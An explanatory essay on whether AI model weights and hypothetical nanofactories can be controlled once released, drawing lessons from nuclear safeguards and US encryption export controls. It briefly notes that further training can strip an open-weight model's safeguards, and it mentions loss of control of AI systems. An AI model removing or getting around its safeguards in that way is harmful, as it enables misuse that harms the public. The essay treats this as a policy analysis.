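# Can advanced AI and nanotechnology be restricted once they exist?

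## What makes a technology easy to copy and hard to restrict

Technology control is the effort to limit who may possess a technology and what they may do with it. Governments have tried to control weapons, drugs, machine tools and software, mostly by guarding physical objects. A customs officer can open a crate, and an inspector can count drums of chemicals. Guarding works less well when a technology consists largely of information, because a person who passes information on still has it afterwards. Advanced AI is largely information, since a trained AI model is a computer file. The same would be partly true of a nanofactory, a machine that nobody has built. It would assemble products out of molecules by following a design file, and it could assemble more nanofactories the same way.

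AI researchers also use the word "control" to mean getting a machine to follow its operators' orders. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, classes loss of control as a malfunction of AI systems and treats malicious use as a separate risk. Restricting access mainly addresses malicious use. Solving one problem does little to solve the other, because a model that follows every order will also follow those of someone who wants to poison people, and a model may still fail to follow its owner's orders even if nobody can steal it.

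The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, an undated essay from a group that promotes nanotechnology, expresses the hope that AI could differ from every earlier powerful technology because its builders might give it good judgement of its own. The essay compares other inventions to guns for children lost in the woods, and says AI could be "an adult". This helps with the problem of access only if the good judgement survives when a stranger has the model file. In present models it may not, because enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

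### Objects and ideas

The economist Paul Romer shared a Nobel prize in 2018 for work that rests on a distinction between objects and ideas, which Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*. A gallon of gasoline is an object, so if one driver burns it, nobody else can. Oral rehydration therapy is an idea. A few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, keep a child with diarrhoea alive, and any number of parents can use the recipe without making it scarcer. Economists call objects rival and ideas non-rival. "Copyable good" is a plainer name for something that people can duplicate at almost no cost while the first holder keeps it.

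In Romer's notation, *Y* = *F*(*A*, *X*), where *A* is the stock of knowledge, *X* is all the rival inputs (laboratories, ingredients, chemists) and *Y* is the number of doses of a drug produced. A firm can double its output by building a second laboratory and doubling *X*, without inventing the drug again, so *F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2*Y*. Economists see this as good for growth, but it also makes a technology harder to restrict, because the instructions for one dose also work for a million. However, no one can produce any doses without *X*, however large *A* is.

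Three properties determine how hard a technology is to restrict. The first is how easy it is to copy. *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (Phoenix, 2002) uses the example of a stolen car, which leaves the thief with one more car and the owner with one less. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not know it was copied.

A technology is also harder to restrict when copies of it are easy to hide. Large plants are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calculated that a cluster of 20,000 leading AI chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting storage and networking. A model file stored on a disk, however, draws no power. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers who publish such a file can no longer observe or trace its final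 use.

The last property is whether anyone can take the technology back once it has been released. In *Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, an 1813 letter about patents, Jefferson observed that a person can keep an idea to himself as long as he tells nobody, but that once he divulges it "the receiver cannot dispossess himself of it". Released AI models are almost as hard to take back. Websites that host them can remove one, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere.

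A technology that is easy to copy and hide can still be restricted. A house key is one example, because the owner can change the lock, which has the same effect as recalling every copy. A company that keeps its AI model on its own computers has similar control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring use, limiting its rate, revoking access, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model among the things such a host can do. The host can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded.

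### What an AI model consists of

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a program shows the network huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored in a file.

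Using the file requires code that loads its numbers and applies them to a user's request, and chips that do the arithmetic. People usually call this processing power "compute", whether they measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations. Training a model takes far more compute than running it. Sastry and colleagues guessed in 2024 that a single copy of a large trained model might run on only a few dozen chips. The first copy of a model is therefore very expensive to produce, while a second copy needs only some disk space. Running that copy is more expensive than storing it but less expensive than training the model.

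Developers decide how much of an AI model to release. Users of a closed model send requests over a network and never receive the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer often withholds the training code and data.

### What molecular manufacturing is meant to be

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is the proposed building of large objects from very small parts, with every atom in its intended place. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that looked into the subject as a possible source of catastrophe, stressed that data files would define the products and that the machines, called nanofactories, could make more nanofactories. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea in 1986, later estimated that a mature system would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours),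 and that a set of such machines could double itself in the same time. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a box that might fit on a desktop, use simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or propane as raw material, and need electric power and cooling.

It is still unclear whether any of this can work. According to Open Philanthropy, a review by the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable basis for prediction. Open Philanthropy also reports that Britain's Royal Society saw no evidence that such machines were possible.

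Laboratory work has since advanced from a very low starting point. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used molecules standing on a surface as tools to place carbon atoms, two at a time, at chosen spots on a silicon chip at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The basic step succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms, whereas a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the same company, reports removing silicon atoms under similar control. In December 2026, Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* still called the nanofactory a long-term goal, so any argument about restricting one concerns a design that has not been built.

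### Phoenix's three systems of ethics

The most useful of those arguments comes from Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, who argued in late 2002 that no single kind of institution could manage such a machine. He started from Jane Jacobs's book *Systems of Survival*, which describes two codes of conduct. Guardian ethics suit armies, police and governments, whose work is mostly zero-sum, meaning that one side gains what the other loses. Guardians prize loyalty, use force when they must, and shun trade. Commercial ethics suit positive-sum dealings, where both sides gain, as when a farmer with too much wheat trades with one who has too many eggs. Traders need honesty and contracts, and must avoid force.

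Phoenix added Information ethics to these, for what he called unlimited-sum situations, in which copying costs almost nothing and every copy benefits somebody. The programmers who wrote the free operating system Linux followed this ethic. They published their work, wanted as many users as possible, and asked for credit instead of payment.

Phoenix held that one organisation cannot follow two of these codes at once. Jacobs had described a police department that adopted a sensible commercial practice by paying its officers a bonus for each arrest, which led them to make false arrests. A problem that falls under several codes therefore needs several organisations, each following one code.

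A nanofactory would involve security, commerce and free sharing. *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (Phoenix, 2002) describes a hypothetical one that weighs about two pounds, runs on methanol, and copies itself in about an hour from less than a dollar's worth of feedstock. It could make weapons, drugs and surveillance devices too small to see, which would concern the people responsible for security. Developing its many useful products takes investors. Most of the benefit would come from free sharing, since a user could email a blueprint to the factory and give away copies of the factory itself.

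Phoenix argued that leaving the factory wholly uncontrolled would be a very bad idea, because it could make dangerous products and violate intellectual property on a large scale. He also argued against complete control, which would forgo an enormous relief of poverty and would fail anyway. People would want the factory badly enough to buy it on a black market, and smuggling would be impossible to prevent because a small factory can make a bigger one and a big one can make thousands. He proposed supplying everyone with a capable factory that is blocked from making a short list of products. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) developed this design further. Foresight Institute's earlier *Administering Nanotechnology* outlined a governing body with three branches, one for each code, and offered a rule of thumb that regulation should be enough for reasonable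 safety but not so much that it creates a black market.

The case against having no control at all is easy to accept, but the case against total control is incomplete. Smuggling becomes unstoppable only after an unrestricted factory has got out, so the argument shows how bad the first breach would be without showing that it must happen. To complete the argument, Phoenix predicted that someone would develop the technology whatever any one country did, and pointed to the research programmes of China, Europe and Japan.

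Cheap legal factories would draw away customers who want cheap shoes, but not those who want prohibited products. Phoenix's compromise should therefore reduce the number of illicit factories, perhaps by a great deal, but may not eliminate them. Because the factories can copy themselves, whether any remain matters more than how many.

### Control points and four questions

There are several steps between knowing how a technology works and using it. Each is a control point, where somebody may be able to keep count, refuse permission or stop the work.

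| Control point | AI model | Nanofactory (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training methods, in papers and in researchers' heads | Chemistry and machine design |
| File | The weights | The design file for a product, or for another factory |
| Machine that executes the file | AI chips, in a data centre or a private computer | The nanofactory itself |
| Scarce inputs | The same chips, and power to run them | At first, a working factory; later, feedstock, power and cooling |
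| User | An account holder, or anyone with a copy | Whoever owns a factory or can send it a design |

A would-be user has to get past every one of these barriers, so a controller needs only one that holds. Knowledge is seldom an effective barrier. Sastry and colleagues note that skill is difficult to measure and that privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit what a government may do about it. Once someone has published the file, it is almost as hard to restrict. Machines and inputs are easier to restrict because they are physical objects that officials can count. Rules aimed at the user mostly work through the threat of punishment, which requires someone to be able to identify the offender.

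How easy a technology is to copy and how hard it is to restrict depend on four things: what people can copy, what stays scarce after they have copied it, how anyone would notice a breach, and whether anyone can undo a release. People can't copy gasoline, and the fuel itself stays scarce. A missing tanker would reveal a breach, and the gasoline can be recovered until somebody burns it. People can copy all of the recipe for oral rehydration solution, and almost nothing they need to use it is scarce, because salt and sugar are everywhere. Nobody would notice a breach, and nobody could undo a release. AI models and nanofactories lie somewhere between these two examples, depending mostly on what stays scarce after people copy them.

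AI and nanotechnology also differ in what copying them requires and provides. A nanofactory is a physical object, so copying it takes material and time. If Phoenix's two-pound machine and all its offspring copied themselves every hour, there would be almost 17 million of them after a day, and they would have consumed at least 15,000 tonnes of methanol. Somebody would notice deliveries on that scale. Copying a model's weights has no such limit, but the new owner can use the model only if they already have the chips to run it, and processing power that one user is occupying is unavailable to another. Copying a nanofactory produces the hardware itself. Its feedstock would be ordinary fuel, which no government could ration tightly without rationing everybody's heating.

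The difference might not last if both technologies existed. Phoenix expected computer circuits to be among a nanofactory's first products, and Drexler's list of applications includes computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Anyone with an unrestricted nanofactory could then make the chips to run a copied model.

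## Nuclear weapons: known designs, scarce material

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a dangerous technology that has spread to few countries because one ingredient is hard to get. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. People who want to limit AI by counting chips often compare the chips to uranium.

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Mined uranium can't do this because less than 1% of it is the isotope uranium-235. Raising that share, called enrichment, usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and extracting it takes a heavily shielded chemical plant. To make either material, a state has to build a large facility and run it for a long time.

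### How the designs spread

After the Second World War, many people believed that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only published sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever unknown country might want a bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, has released heavily censored reports on it.

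The physicists could read anything public and could ask for unclassified help, including time on the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal whether they were on the right track. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. By the end of that year Dobson and Selden had a final design, after about three person-years of work. The weapon would have been too big for a missile, but a truck could have carried it. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, later told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

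Nobody built the weapon, so the result rests on the judgement of Livermore's experts. The physicists were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Still, three people produced the design, whereas producing the material would have taken several hundred. In the experiment's own cost estimate, plutonium production was the main expense, at about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants and $10 million a year to run them.

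In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all of it came from unclassified sources, but the physicist Hans Bethe swore that some of the ideas appeared nowhere in the public literature. The judge, Robert Warren, sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), reasoning that nobody could reverse a nuclear war, whereas a later court could correct a wrongful ban.

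Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because building one takes a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. But he feared the article would let a medium-sized country skip some approaches that don't work, and he thought even delaying such a country was worthwhile.

The ban delayed the article by about eight months. Physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the Department of Energy classified the letter and seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another paper published a second letter, from a private citizen, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran Morland's article that November. India announced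 a hydrogen bomb test in 1998, and North Korea announced one in 2017. Whether the article saved either country time is unknown, but both had run large state programmes for decades.

The most serious leak involved weapon designs. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, ran a smuggling network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, reports that Libya bought nearly complete blueprints for a warhead that China had tested in 1966. He believes Khan used the design to help sell the more expensive centrifuges.

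In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from the Tinners, a family of engineers who worked with Khan. The files included smaller and more advanced designs than Libya's. The Swiss government decided in November 2007 to destroy them, and international inspectors supervised the destruction. According to Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, there were reportedly copies by then on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs. At the end of 2008 the Swiss found that they had not destroyed all of their own copies. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* describes 58 pages on making nuclear weapons that turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive. Officials kept these pages until the Tinners' trial was over and then destroyed them.

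### What Libya could not buy

Libya wanted a bomb and had money and a weapon design, but it never came close to having one. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, covers two decades of the attempt. Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a Libyan official turned him down because the work looked too demanding for the country's industry. Libya bought information from him around 1990, then felt that it had overpaid.

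Libya later received whole machines, the first in 1997, when it got 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It had one working by October 2000. It went on to order 10,000 of a more advanced type, and parts arrived in bulk from late 2002, but without the rotors, the parts that spin. When Libya renounced the programme in December 2003, it had not enriched any uranium. The agency also concluded that Libya lacked the ability to design or make weapon components, even with blueprints. Libya was therefore short of both industrial skill and fissile material, and its failure does not show which shortage mattered more.

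Libya's centrifuge parts went to the United States in 2004, which ended its nuclear programme. Nobody can recover the designs in the Tinner files this way. A senior IAEA official asked Albright how the authorities could recover them when they were not sure who had them.

### Weighing the material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The checking is mostly bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors work out

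material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and losses − closing stock

and then test whether the figures are true. They count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, compare records, and leave seals and cameras behind. A plant operator who wanted to cheat could falsify the records, put dummy fuel in place of real fuel, or borrow material from another plant while the inspectors were visiting.

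Small discrepancies are normal, so the IAEA needs to know how much missing material would matter. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts if everything else were ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert |
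|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

Raw uranium is not the scarce material. Libya could do nothing with the 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate it had imported, although this was well over 100 significant quantities.

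Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a bomb can be made with less than the significant quantity, though people often take that amount for the minimum. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded already. The 8 kg figure is thus partly a budget decision, and a state might be able to divert enough plutonium for a weapon while taking less than 8 kg.

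Safeguards may also detect a loss too late. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by its own estimates, a well-prepared state could have finished a weapon's metal parts by then. Losses are also harder to detect at very large plants, because measurement errors grow with the amount of material. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 0.1%, the uncertainty would be 8 kg.

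Even so, few control systems have covered so much. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations. According to a June 2026 European Union statement, the agency has now reached its strongest finding, that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, for 75 states. It is still evaluating another 63.

### States that built weapons, and plants that inspectors missed

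India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors in those countries see only the items each government has agreed to submit. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six weapons while outside the treaty.

Iraq was a member, and inspectors visited its declared sites while it worked on enrichment elsewhere. They learned the extent of that work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Libya, also a member, hid its imports of uranium compounds for years. The agency learned of the programme when Libya announced it, two months after Western intelligence services intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts. Bookkeeping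 works well for material that a state has declared, but it reveals little about undeclared plants.

Accounting can also fail where it once worked. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A year later the agency could not state the stockpile's size or location. Commercial satellite images had shown vehicles coming and going at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

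Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds any nuclear material. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran says talks about monitoring cannot go ahead while it is under threat of attack. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites on 19 November.

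War alone does not explain this, because the agency did reach a conclusion about Ukraine's material for 2025, as the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna noted, and Ukraine let the inspectors in. Iran's uranium is as hard to make as ever, but a few hundred kilograms of it are much easier to hide than the plants that produced it. Fissile material is therefore easier to control while it is being produced than afterwards.

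### Scarcity, treaties and lack of desire

For private groups, scarcity probably explains most of the record. Al-Qaeda wanted a nuclear weapon, and no treaty or ally held it back. Decades after the experiment, Selden thought that a terrorist group could build one if it had real technical skill and a lot of resources. Such a group would almost certainly have to steal or buy the fissile material, since it could hardly run an enrichment plant unnoticed.

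Scarcity of material explains much less about why some rich countries have no nuclear weapons. Japan has the engineers to build a bomb and several tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, which is hundreds of significant quantities, but it has not built one. The American promise to defend Japan and the public memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are likelier reasons than scarcity. South Korea started a weapons programme in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure. South Africa dismantled its six weapons once its government no longer saw a use for them. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and most have never seriously tried to build a weapon.

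A poor country can also overcome this scarcity if it is determined enough. Pakistan and North Korea made their own fissile material, at great cost and over many years. Iraq and Libya tried to build weapons despite being treaty members, but their membership meant they had to work in secret, and Libya came to depend on smugglers who never delivered the centrifuge rotors.

These causes are hard to separate because each reinforces the others. A cheap bomb would tempt governments that now see no point in an expensive one, and inspectors could not enforce a treaty on an ingredient as common as salt. There are probably nine nuclear powers rather than 20 mainly because many capable countries chose not to build weapons. But that restraint is enough only because the capable parties are a few dozen governments, which have allies to reassure them and a great deal to lose. If any determined group could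 make fissile material, restraint by countries such as Japan would not protect anyone from a group that chose to build a bomb.

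## Encryption software: export controls on something anyone could copy

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Any personal computer can do this, and it requires no scarce ingredient like plutonium. The United States nevertheless listed encryption software as a munition until 1996, and for most of the 1990s a company needed a licence to sell strong encryption products abroad.

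The listing dated from the years after the Second World War, when armies and governments bought nearly all encryption equipment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the State Department on which exports to allow. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that unscrambles it.

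*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) says the government then sought the same power over cryptographic research that it claimed over atomic research. The NSA hoped a committee of academics would recommend legal limits on publishing, but the committee proposed only that authors send in their papers voluntarily. The government could still control cryptographic products, though it had lost control of the ideas behind them.

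### Weak versions for export

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. If the cipher is well designed, an eavesdropper can do no better than try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. In 1992 the government agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to approve exports quickly if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. That allows 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of the time could crack a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. At that speed, cracking a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own standard for civilian encryption, would have taken more than 5,000 years.

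The 40-bit limit wasn't ideal for the NSA either. Its equipment had to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second each, and even weak encryption would have hampered this if a few percent of the world's messages had used it.

The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened products sold in the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of a product was expensive, and if Americans got a stronger version, foreign customers would have known they were getting a weaker product. Some large companies made two versions anyway, but many others sold the weak one to everybody.

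### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. In *Author's preface to the book* (1995), he says he rushed to release it in 1991 because a Senate bill included a resolution that communications systems should let the government read messages. That June somebody posted PGP to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, and it spread around the world. Zimmermann said he had not posted it himself, and his lawyer said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that he "gave it to friends".

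Prosecutors investigated PGP's spread as a possible illegal export. In September 1993 a grand jury ordered two companies that sold or planned to sell versions of the program to hand over their records. Zimmermann thought the case made PGP more popular. Meanwhile, programmers in several countries kept improving the program, whose main cipher had come from Switzerland, and by late 1994 very little of his original code remained.

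The threat of prosecution did affect people the government could identify. Zimmermann left one American contributor, Hal Finney, out of his acknowledgements because prosecutors could easily have reached him. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without giving a reason, and one of them warned that anyone planning to put encryption online had "better check with the State Department first".

While he was still under investigation, Zimmermann had MIT Press publish PGP's source code, the text programmers write, as a book in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The export rules covered disks but not paper. In 1994 the State Department had let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk of the same code. The government never challenged the PGP book. According to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a post to a cryptography mailing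 list, people legally carried printed copies of a later version to Europe in 1997 and scanned them back into working code.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise in which telephones would contain a government-designed chip, the Clipper chip. Its 80-bit cipher was much stronger than those in most products on sale. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, which would release the halves to investigators who had legal authority for a wiretap. With every call, the chip would also send its identity and a copy of that call's key in a form investigators could unlock.

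Few people outside the government liked the idea. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that two of the 320 comments the federal standards agency received were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would use the one code the government held the keys to.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that people could use Clipper's strong cipher without allowing wiretaps. The receiving chip would not work unless the extra field was valid, but it tested this only with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the field. A user could generate random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and investigators could learn nothing from the fake field. Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow to Clipper, though 80% of Americans polled that March had already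 opposed the chip.

From 1997 the government let companies export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop systems from which investigators could recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, but by then customers expected 128-bit encryption.

### Whether code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the source code, a paper about the method, and instructions in plain English. It exempted the paper only after Bernstein sued. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component.

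The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that source code can be speech because programmers write it for each other to read, much as mathematicians use equations. Computers can't run source code until another program translates it into machine instructions. The court found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, had no firm deadline for deciding, and faced no court review.

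Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought source code was mainly a tool. He wrote that most people who want encryption code want to use it and have no interest in any message it conveys. The majority kept its ruling narrow by saying that much software is not expressive and leaving open the status of machine instructions.

In 1979 the government had argued that publishing the hydrogen bomb article would immediately harm the nation. It did not argue this about Snuffle, and a court might treat more dangerous code differently. The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before any rehearing took place. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000.

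### What the controls delayed

The controls did not keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. People could download PGP for free, and nobody could recall the copies. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries outside the United States. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

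The controls were better at keeping strong encryption out of the products that most people used. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. They had no reason to favor it, since Diffie had testified to Congress against Clipper and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that had also opposed the chip. But they say encryption also spread slowly because it was hard to build into communication systems and was of little use to people until those they wrote to had it too. Nobody knows how much sooner it would have spread without the controls.

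Even this partial success was valuable to the NSA. An agency that sifts huge numbers of foreign messages benefits when most people don't encrypt theirs, even if some of its targets do. When encryption is rare, an encrypted message also stands out as worth recording.

The export versions did harm long after the rules had changed. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which forced a vulnerable browser to use a weak key left over from the 1990s. The key was 512 bits long, which is too short for this kind of encryption, and by 2015 an attacker could break one in hours and then steal passwords and other personal information. FREAK affected Apple and Android devices connecting to hundreds of thousands of websites, and possibly millions. Researchers announced a similar weakness, Logjam, that May. Kehl and colleagues blame the decision to split products into domestic and export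 versions. Engineers share the blame, because they could have removed the weak option at any time after 2000.

### Why the government gave up

The White House announced in September 1999 that it would lift most of the controls, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell products with keys of any length to foreign businesses and individuals, usually after a technical review. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could post free source code online after emailing the government its web address.

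The embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained. But posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to those countries, so in practice the government stopped trying to control who copied free code.

The White House relaxed the controls eight years after PGP had spread abroad, so ease of copying does not explain the timing. The government had kept the controls because they still slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products. Foreign competition made them more expensive, since a customer in Germany who wanted 128-bit keys could buy from a non-American company. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The institute supported Bernstein in court, so its figures may be high, but banks and online shops plainly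 needed strong encryption, as did the armed forces, which wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software.

Commercial demand probably mattered most. A bill to relax the controls had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives, and was heading for a vote when the White House announced the change. The new rules also suggest that business was the main concern. Officials relaxed the controls on retail products but still required licences to sell foreign governments the equipment that protects large communication networks. That equipment had no mass market, and national networks were the main target of American interception.

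Free source code brought in no export revenue, so commerce explains that part of the change less well. The new rule mentions the "open source" approach, in which programmers share their code publicly and anyone may improve it. No single manufacturer is responsible for such code, which makes it hard to license. Bernstein's lawsuit probably mattered too. Diffie and Landau believe that officials feared losing in the Supreme Court, which the new rules helped them avoid.

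### Comparing model weights with encryption

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that AI model weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace, but less well on files. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes that governments should regulate the chips that run models instead of trying to stop the files from spreading.

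Gomes cites Kehl and colleagues for the claim that the encryption controls failed because code is easy to copy. But Kehl and colleagues give much of the credit to a long campaign by companies and civil liberties groups, and they deny that the outcome was inevitable. The history does support the narrower claim that a government cannot keep a published file from people determined to get it.

That failure could matter more with AI. Delaying the ordinary use of encryption helped the NSA even though some criminals had PGP. But keeping a model's weights out of ordinary products does little to stop a few people from using the model to make a weapon if they can still download the weights.

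Weights might also have a weaker claim to be speech. The court in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that programmers read source code, but nobody can read a model's weights and follow a method in them. Printing the weights would not help much either, because a model with 100 billion of them would fill 100 million pages at 1,000 numbers to a page.

The main objection to the comparison is that PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, while a large model needs specialised chips. Competitors also can't recreate such a model from a textbook, as they could a cipher, because training one costs so much. Gomes accepts much of this, since the case for regulating chips depends on chips being hard to get. But Gomes notes that people already run compressed versions of smaller models on consumer machines, and for those models the comparison with encryption is much closer.

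## The nanofactory that refuses to build forbidden products

An ordinary computer runs any encryption program its owner loads onto it, which is one reason the American export controls only partly contained encryption. In January 2003 Phoenix and Mike Treder, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology together, proposed a nanofactory without that weakness. Anyone could own one, but it would build only the designs that an authority had approved. Their plan is still the most detailed one for restricting nanotechnology once it exists.

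### Drexler's sealed laboratories

Eric Drexler described an earlier scheme in his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. It was meant to let researchers experiment freely with assemblers, microscopic machines that would build things molecule by molecule, without a dangerous one escaping. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book that Drexler co-wrote and that Foresight Institute has put online, explains how the scheme would work.

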